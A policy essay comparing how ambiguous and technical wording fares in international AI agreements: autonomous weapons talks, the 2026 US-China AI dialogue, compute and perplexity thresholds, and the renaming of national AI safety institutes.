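The new mandate still goes further than the old one. The 2023 mandate, quoted by UNODA (2025), the disarmament office, required the experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Now they have to produce the instrument itself. Both mandates include the phrase about not prejudging the instrument's nature. A Dutch government briefing, Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, called the 2023 wording "a carefully crafted formula", and that wording has kept all the major military powers in the talks.

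#### How participants judged it

The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, though it called the large majority in favour of negotiations a strong signal. It had already told the conference that the September elements did little more than confirm general principles. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, and noted that the second ban was left out despite wide support.

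Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch found it disappointing. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that a diplomat from a country that wants a treaty told Reuters the mandate "could have been much worse". The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a significant step forward, in a release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

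Løvold slightly overstates the case in thinking that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, because Washington had asked for an explicitly non-binding text and a five-year mandate. The treaty's supporters got a deadline in 2028 and a chance to recommend a protocol. But under a consensus rule, leaving legal force undecided favours whichever side is content with no agreement. If the group can't agree in 2028, there will be no protocol, which is the outcome Russia and the United States prefer.

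The United States and Russia could have stayed out of a protocol, as the United States did with the one on online racism. They fought the wording anyway, which suggests they expected even a treaty they had not joined to put pressure on them. The supporters could now write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That treaty could include the phrase "meaningful human control", but the countries that build most of the weapons would probably not join.

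Wording about rights has also turned out differently where states can vote. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international human rights law applies to these weapons. The rolling text of the same month referred to international law in general and singled out only the law of armed conflict.

### When open wording lasts

| | Who settles the meaning | What depends on it | Result |
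|---|---|---|---|
| "Gender" in the Rome Statute | A prosecutor and judges | Few cases in the early years | The wording held and gradually acquired a meaning |
| Water in a drought | Two governments, one of which controls the supply | A dry country's water | A crisis within five years |
| "Human control" of weapons | Each state for itself, so far | How armies fight | Everyone stayed in the talks, but the wording grew weaker |

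A trusted interpreter seems to matter most. States that disliked the prosecutor's reading of "gender" could not veto it. The interpreter doesn't have to be a court. The committee that grades human rights institutions cannot compel anyone, but governments care about its grades.

Ambiguity also lasts longer when little depends on it. The gap in the water agreement was harmless in wet years but became dangerous in one dry winter. Negotiators can't always tell which gaps will stay harmless, but they can ask what event would force the parties to choose one interpretation, and who would suffer while they argued.

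Regular meetings help less than diplomats tend to hope. They let the CCW experts agree on what an autonomous weapon is, which they could not do ten years earlier. But each session also gave states that wanted weaker commitments another chance to delete parts of the text. Meetings keep an ambiguous text under discussion, but they improve it only if the participants want roughly the same thing or can decide without unanimity.

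AI safety agreements clearly meet only the last of these conditions. Governments see each other at summits, at the UN's dialogue and in Geneva, and will keep doing so. They have no interpreter they all trust. The UN's scientific panel may not prescribe policy, and the national institutes that test models answer to their own governments. The stakes of the wording vary by clause and can change suddenly. A disagreement over what "inclusive" means in a preamble might do no harm for years. A disagreement over "appropriate" testing would also seem minor until a tested model helped someone to attack a hospital network. Each government would then have a strong interest in its own reading. The country where the developer is based would also hold most of the evidence, much as Israel controlled the water.

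Drafters can prepare for disputes over a vague term more easily than they can agree on its definition. Just as Israel and Jordan knew in 1994 that there would be droughts, states that sign an AI agreement know that there will be incidents. These states could leave "appropriate" undefined but name in advance the experts who will give a non-binding opinion, within 30 days, on whether a disputed test met the standard. A government that refuses even this probably values the word because nobody can hold it to any meaning, and its partners would do better to learn that before they sign.

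## Whether technical terms escape the dispute

The case for narrow commitments depends on technical wording being neutral and stable. A date or a number should mean the same thing to every government, before and after an election. The AI commitments that the United States and China made between 2024 and 2026 are a good test of neutrality because they contain almost no ethics language to dispute. Compute thresholds are a better test of stability.

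### The nuclear sentence of 2024

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the agreements of September 2026, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

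The sentence covers one decision, and each president could accept it without sharing the other's view of rights or fairness. Both also gave up little by accepting it, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision.

The Lima sentence also leaves a gap because it covers only the decision itself. The United States had promised more in its 2022 nuclear policy, which kept a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a strike because of it, both governments would still have kept the Lima commitment, since a human controlled the decision.

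The sentence lasted longer than the dialogue that preceded it. Officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 but reached very limited consensus and no agreement, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Brookings reports that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society notes that the dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

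### One agreement, two names for its subject

The two governments started again in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected officials to try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model. The two sides held a first discussion within their trade talks, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). The agreement that followed defines no terms, and the versions the two governments published use different names for the technology.

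The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet released late on 25 September. China's State Council published an English version the next day, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both English texts. The Chinese text is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

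| | White House | State Council, in English | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 ("China-US AI dialogue") |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | 人工智能相关风险和惠益 (the same, with "AI") |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月 ("November this year") |
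| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | 人工智能事件 ("AI incidents" or "AI events") |

The English versions are otherwise so similar that officials probably worked from a common draft. The name was apparently the only thing they could not agree on. However, the White House claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan also reports that the two leaders agreed on this name.

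China's foreign ministry did not confirm this. Zhao's *美方用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”，外交部回应* (2026) reports that a spokesperson, asked about the term on 26 September, replied that China "respects" the American wording and that the parties could discuss it further and "seek consensus". Governments don't usually offer to seek consensus on something they have already agreed on. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI" throughout, as do later Chinese statements. China most likely accepted the Americans' use of the term without adopting it.

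The difference does little harm now, because each government knows what the other means. Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI. He told the UN in September that the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake, according to Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a column on the Chinese site Huxiu. But specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would prohibit building them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also used the word this way in November, when they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

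On the specialists' reading, a channel for "SI incidents" would be useless for today's systems. No official intends that, and the context rules it out. The ambiguity could cause trouble later if negotiators copied "SI" as agreed language into a text that sets limits. A promise to pause "SI development" could then mean pausing all AI or only a kind that does not yet exist. Negotiators could prevent this with one sentence stating that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing in any text between the two countries.

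### What the incident channel is for

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kinds of notification each government would give the other. According to Stan, the United States had proposed an alert system before the summit for incidents that count as national security threats, but the published texts do not include this limit. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described a direct channel for "serious" incidents, according to a paraphrase in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but neither text uses that word.

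Wang Zhiyuan asks whether the two governments would decide separately or jointly that an incident was a serious threat to national security. If one side writes the definition, Wang argues, it can use the channel to pressure the other whenever it likes, rather than to communicate. The difficulty is real, though this is one commentator's explanation of Chinese caution and not official policy.

The column retells a CNN report that shows why. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American analysts used a chatbot to process intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. Beijing would surely want to be told of the error. Washington could answer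 that software had written a bad report, a human had caught it, and there was no incident to declare. Although "AI incident" sounds like a technical term, using it here would leave the two governments arguing about responsibility and secrecy.

Some Chinese specialists have proposed working on shared vocabulary. One, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, warns that either country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommends talks on narrow topics, including terminology. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, suggests borrowing three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks.

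The categories in the International AI Safety Report are less neutral than they look. The January 2025 edition classed bias as a malfunction and the gap between countries in AI research as a systemic risk. Governments that adopted the list would be agreeing to discuss two subjects that are usually discussed in ethical terms. That might be useful, because an American official who refuses to discuss "equity" may be willing to discuss bias as a malfunction.

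### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in three ways, each covering something slightly different.

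| Wording | Source | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, 2024 | One decision |
| Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Bessent, 2026 | Every military decision by an AI system, however small |
| SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Bessent, 2026 | Only "major" actions |
| No "major military operation" launched "without a human being involved" | Bessent, 2026 | Only the launch of a "major" operation |
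| AI "always remains under human control" | Xi, in China's account, 2026 | All AI, with no mention of military decisions |

Suppose an AI system on a warship chooses which of several approaching drones to shoot down. This is a military decision, so Bessent's broadest wording would require a human. It is probably not a "major" operation, so his narrowest wording would not.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control". In his speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", while Xi spoke of "control", so the choice of words that divides the autonomous weapons talks now arises in the bilateral talks too.

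Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for human control of AI but does not report an agreement on military AI. The omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong, because governments choose what to include in such accounts. But in 2024 both governments reported the same sentence. So far only the American side has described this agreement, so an outsider should treat it as the American version of a conversation.

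It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's account mentions a session. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The month was the most precise term in the September agreement and left no room for interpretation, but outsiders can't check whether it was met unless one of the governments announces a meeting.

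### What narrow scope protected

There is a good argument that the talks got this far because they were narrow. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain risk dialogues when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in taking part. One of their models is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' navies and air forces discuss safety at sea.

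Events in autumn 2026 support them. According to Wang Zhiyuan, on 8 September American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. The US trade representative said export controls on chips were not on the agenda. The AI talks went ahead anyway. On 16 November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and three days later the presidents met as planned.

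However, a dialogue with a narrow scope can still be interrupted for reasons unrelated to the wording of its agreement. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

The two governments also still disagree about what the AI dialogue is for. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to China's foreign ministry that the new mechanism seemed closer to the American approach, which was limited to safety and alerts, than to the Chinese one, which had included ethical guidelines. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not address the comparison and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for a fair global system, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable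 rules and standards" and called for AI to be "inclusive", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In September Kratsios had rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan.

China signed a text without ethics language and kept using such language elsewhere. The narrow wording let both governments sign without settling whether their talks should lead to rules for everyone. They will face that question again when one of them proposes a rule.

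### How a compute threshold ages

A numerical threshold avoids arguments about adjectives, but its effect can change even if the number doesn't. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier, so on Kaplan's figures the legal definition misses part of it.

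The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that pace continues, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls like this:

operations needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

A slower estimate from 2024, also by Ho and colleagues, had the requirement halving about every eight months.

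| Time from now | Sixfold improvement a year | Halving every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

The superintelligence draft lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips without declaring them. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, those chips would need almost 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about eleven months to perform 4.6 × 10²³. At the faster rate of progress, the smaller number would be enough by the third year to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today. A small company whose chips nobody inspects could then train a model that now needs a giant data centre.

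These figures are rough. Past efficiency gains may not continue at the same rate, and a treaty that restricted research, as the draft does, would slow them. Two models with the same benchmark scores may also differ in how dangerous they are. But even at the slower estimated rate, a fixed threshold would be eight times too lenient within two years.

A threshold on training also misses some ways of making a model more capable. A distilled model gets much of its ability from another developer's training run, so the text would have to specify whether the computing operations in that run count toward the threshold. Given American accusations of distillation against Chinese companies, negotiators could not treat this question as purely technical.

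Kaplan's article also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check such a limit. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Inspectors with access to a data centre could make more accurate estimates, but without inspections governments depend on what companies disclose.

Computing power can still be worth regulating. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a limit on the total number of chips would constrain experiments as well as single training runs. That limit would also become outdated, but a developer could not get around it just by splitting the work into smaller runs.

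### Perplexity as a replacement

If computing power is an unreliable sign of ability, a limit could apply to ability itself. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

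A language model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the pieces that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a passage has four pieces, and the model gave each correct piece in turn a probability of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is about 2.8, meaning the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would be a minimum score.

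Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit applies to the finished model, so a more efficient training method doesn't make it obsolete. Perplexity also takes little computation to measure, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which skills matter.

Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The last objection seems the most serious for a safety agreement. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at completing long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more capable in the ways that worry governments most.

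A company could game this test more easily than most, because it would want a bad score. It could train a model to predict the test passages poorly while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. Inspectors could keep the passages secret, but then governments would have to agree on who chooses them and in which language. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into pieces, which differs between companies and between English and Chinese. Engineers can correct for this by scoring per character or byte, though a Chinese character carries more information than an English letter.

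The measure is also hard to relate to human ability. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that even fairly small models of the time predicted text better than people did. By this measure, AI passed humans years ago, when it could do few jobs well. A limit would therefore have to be set some distance beyond human performance, and the measure doesn't show what distance is dangerous.

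The proposal would also still require a judgement, since a company that reaches a limit must show that its safeguards are "adequate". Both companies would be subject to the limits they are debating, so neither is a neutral judge of the measure. Their dispute is still easier to settle than one about the meaning of "inclusive", because researchers could test whether models with similar perplexity differ in dangerous abilities, and the result should change minds on either side.

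### What an updating rule can repair

An updating rule can correct a number that goes out of date in a predictable direction, if the rule works quickly enough. A procedure like the Montreal Protocol's takes about a year. If progress is sixfold a year, the new number would be six times too lenient on the day it took effect, unless the parties had allowed for this in advance.

Domestic law can be updated faster than an international agreement because one body has the authority to change it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change that figure in response to "algorithmic improvements", and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risks. California requires a yearly review from 2027, but the legislature has to enact any change. The United States and China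 share no commission or legislature that could make such changes, so either country could block any update.

The two governments could avoid the veto with a threshold that falls automatically. Suppose it fell sixfold every year unless both agreed to stop it. A government that wanted a looser limit would need the other's consent, whereas under an ordinary amendment rule it could refuse to discuss a tighter one. The rate would have to be roughly right. If the governments assumed threefold annual progress and the real figure was sixfold, the limit would be four times too lenient after two years. They could ask a technical body to estimate the rate each year, although they would have to agree on its members and on how it gets data from companies.

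A rule for updating a threshold cannot settle what the threshold is for, and different purposes can require opposite changes. A government that wants to stop anyone from building a model that could help make a pathogen has to lower the threshold as methods improve. A government that wants to regulate only the handful of leading developers may have to raise it as ordinary companies buy more chips. The two governments could agree on the same threshold today and disagree about the first revision.

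The United States and China could also fix some of their texts by declaring "SI" and "AI" equivalent, listing examples of incidents, and replacing "major" with a list of military actions. Better wording could not settle their disagreement over whether their dialogue should lead to global rules, because the two governments want different things from it.

Technical wording removes some disputes. Washington and Beijing created a dialogue without having to agree on "inclusive" or "human rights", and evidence can improve the answer to a dispute about a rate of progress. But disputes about fairness may return when a cap changes. A cap of 10²⁶ operations affects a few companies in two countries. If it fell sixfold a year, it would reach 4.6 × 10²³ in three years and restrict universities and start-ups in countries that have never trained a leading model. Their governments would object that the countries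 that built such models first were now preventing others from doing the same. Many of these governments already mean this when they ask for "equitable access".

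## What is lost when ethics language is taken out

Negotiators may lose several things when they remove ethics language from a safety text, and a government can care about one of them but not the others. Anyone can identify a change in wording by comparing the old and new texts, but it is much harder to show that the change left somebody worse off.

| Possible loss | Example of the wording | Evidence so far |
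|---|---|---|
| Harms no longer covered | "biased outputs and reasoning" | Documented in the British institute's remit; damage to people only predicted |
| People no longer named | "disability, gender and racial equality perspective" | Documented in texts; worse treatment by AI systems only predicted |
| Promises to share benefits | "shared amongst countries at all stages of development" | Documented as a change of emphasis; the promise had no money behind it |
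| Grounds for holding governments to account | "human rights and fundamental freedoms" | Predicted for AI; historians dispute the main precedent |
| Other states' willingness to join | "inclusive and equitable access" | Predicted; most states have so far signed voluntary texts anyway |

The closest observed case is the renaming of government institutes that test advanced AI. During 2025, Britain, the United States and the international network they both belong to removed "safety" from their institutions' names and revised what those institutions work on. None of the three is a treaty, and the governments changed their policies at the same time, so nobody can tell how much effect the new wording had by itself.

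### What the safety institutes dropped

| | Dropped or played down | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | Bias and discrimination | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | A team on criminal misuse |
| US institute, June 2025 | "Safety" and "fairness" as stated aims | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Foreign models, foreign influence, American dominance of standards |
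| International network, December 2025 | "Inclusion" as an area of work | The same ten members; tests in many languages | Guidance for outside evaluators |

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early evaluations. One was societal impacts, which included privacy harms, "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". A new government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, to study crimes such as using AI to make child abuse images.

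In *AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on", and that their work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper. But the paper only set out what the institute would "likely" evaluate, so it doesn't prove that much work on bias was under way. Free speech was not among the 2023 priorities. The institute has also continued to study how well chatbots persuade people, another of the societal impacts on the original list.

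Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected instead to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. Both were reacting to an announcement, so their warnings are predictions.

The United States went further in March 2025, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, told its outside partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update. Wired reported that the earlier partnership agreement had encouraged research on discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth, and that the new one prioritized "reducing ideological bias".

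In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control over AI is not on that list, although "such as" leaves room for it. The same government removed both "ethics" and "safety" from its wording, and perhaps part of the safety work too, which is the loss that people who want to separate safety from ethics hope to prevent.

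The centre still tested models for their values. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the risks of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On politically sensitive questions, those models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST later published a "CCP alignment score" for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. This is sensible to measure, but a government that counts one kind of bias as a security risk and leaves out discrimination has made a judgement about values, which a narrow remit was supposed to avoid.

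The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and "inclusion". Under "inclusion", members hoped to share information and tools with countries at every level of development. A year later the body became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change in terms of trust, adoption and the pace of the technology, without mentioning inclusion. Officials didn't withdraw the 2024 statement, so the promise of inclusion may formally still stand.

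One part of inclusion remained as a technical requirement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that members agreed evaluations should "consider different languages and cultures", because safeguards may work differently depending on where people use a system.

### Whether cooperation on testing continued

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second test, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026)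 reports on the third, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Australia's page on the second test is dated February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its institute, so the new name can't explain the absence.

American officials still contribute to the network's publications. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the testing practices that members had agreed on, and the network's first guidance document, issued in July 2026, builds on a NIST publication. The members plan to produce guidance on AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

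Testing grew within the United States. The centre renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026) notes that developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. In October Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks, the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

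The public now sees less of this work. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump had ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "SI". The administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

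This secrecy may not result from the narrower vocabulary. None of these reports links the two, and the British institute still publishes after dropping bias as a topic.

### People, benefits and signatures

A text that names no group can protect everyone equally if somebody checks the results for each group. Suppose states agree that a model's safeguards may fail in at most 3% of tests, and 95% of the tests are in English and the rest in Kiswahili. If the safeguards fail in 2% of the English tests and 12% of the Kiswahili ones, the overall failure rate is 2.5%, which is within the limit.

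overall failure rate = (0.95 × 2%) + (0.05 × 12%) = 2.5%

The model passes even though its safeguards fail six times as often for Kiswahili speakers. Drafters could fix this without the word "inclusive" by applying the 3% limit to each language separately. They would then have to decide which languages to list and whether to apply the limit separately to women, older people or ethnic minorities too, which would restart the argument about naming groups of people.

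Language has received more attention than other differences between people. The third joint test covered nine languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. By contrast, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guidance document, uses hiring software as an example, but the only choice it describes is whether an evaluator would rather avoid missing strong candidates or filter out weak ones. The example does not mention whether the software treats men and women alike, which an evaluator could test fairly easily by changing the name on otherwise identical applications.

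The promise to share benefits was already weak. Members of the network wrote that they "hope" to increase other countries' capacity and would share tools "where appropriate", with no budget or deadline. Poorer countries therefore lost little that they could have insisted on. They would lose much more if an agreement dropped something like the Montreal Protocol's fund.

So far, little evidence suggests that states decline to join when ethics language is removed. The network has the same ten members under both names, and most of the states that signed in Paris also signed the softer text in New Delhi. But those texts committed them to almost nothing, so they are a poor guide to how states would respond to an agreement with real duties.

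Fewer than half of the parties to the Budapest cybercrime convention have joined its separate protocol on racism.

### The Helsinki Final Act

AI texts are too recent to show whether citizens lose much when rights wording disappears. Historians have debated the value of such wording for decades in the case of the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states, including the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly every country in Europe, signed on 1 August 1975. It was a political declaration and not a treaty. Diplomats sorted the subjects into "baskets":

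- The first basket was security. It contained ten principles, among them inviolable frontiers, non-intervention in internal affairs and respect for human rights, as well as advance notice of large military manoeuvres.
- The second was cooperation in trade, science, technology and the environment.
- The third was humanitarian. It covered family reunification, travel, journalists' working conditions, culture and education.
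- A fourth, shorter part provided for follow-up meetings.

Moscow had sought a European security conference since the 1950s, mainly to confirm the borders that emerged from the Second World War. The Western Europeans withheld agreement on the security passages until the Soviet side made concessions on human rights and the third basket. Under the consensus rule, neither side could secure the passages it wanted without the other's agreement. Soviet leaders thought they were conceding little, since the text was not binding and included the principle of non-intervention. Anatoly Dobrynin, then ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that the humanitarian passages alarmed some members of the Politburo. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them by saying, "We are masters in our own house."

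Daniel Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that Soviet leaders miscalculated when they accepted the human rights language in the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet newspapers printed the full text. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others formed a group in Moscow to monitor whether their government complied. Activists elsewhere in the Soviet bloc followed, including the Charter 77 movement in Czechoslovakia the next January. The Act confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights", so these activists could present themselves as asking a government to keep its word. They sent their findings abroad, the US Congress created a commission to track compliance, and Western diplomats raised individual cases at the follow-up meetings in Belgrade and Madrid. In Thomas's account, repression increasingly put at risk the trade and recognition that communist governments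 wanted, and the opposition gained room to act, which it used in 1989.

Sceptics can point out that a Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, followed by five of exile, and that by September 1982 arrests and emigration had reduced the Moscow group so far that it disbanded. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Stephen Kotkin attributes the collapse of 1989 mainly to the failure of the communist establishments themselves, and points out that outside Poland there was hardly any organised opposition. The activists also had other texts to quote. Soviet protesters had demanded since 1965 that the state obey its own constitution, and Charter 77 relied on the UN human rights covenants as well.

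There is very good evidence for the first half of Thomas's argument, that dissidents used the wording and got Western governments to take it up. His claim that this helped end communist rule is harder to test, because economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were under way in the same years.

The bargain would be hard to repeat for AI. The Soviet Union badly wanted the rest of the text, but the United States, which now objects most to ethics language, is not seeking a multilateral safety agreement that other states could withhold. The dissidents also had fairly specific promises to cite. States had promised to treat requests for family reunification "in a positive and humanitarian spirit", and an activist could list the couples whom officials kept apart. It would be much harder to show that a government had failed to be "inclusive", so citizens might lose little if an AI text dropped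 that word. They would lose more if states no longer repeated the General Assembly's 2024 call to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

### What the parties may gain

Supporters of a text without ethics language expect to finish it sooner, attract more states and write more clearly.

The network provides little evidence that removing ethics language speeds up work. Its first three joint tests all began within about eight months of its founding, under a mission statement full of ethics language. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates from July 2025. The guidance document appeared seven months after the network changed its name. Testing and writing guidance are different work, so the comparison is rough, but the old vocabulary didn't stop engineers from testing models. Ethics language slows diplomats down,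 because they have to agree on the wording. The US-China dialogue is a better example of narrow wording saving time, since the two governments published its terms four months after their leaders agreed to hold it.

The network has gained no members under its new name. The name may have helped keep the United States in, which would be a considerable benefit because so many of the leading developers are American. But no official has given that as the reason for the change, and the United States had already remained a member for months under the old name.

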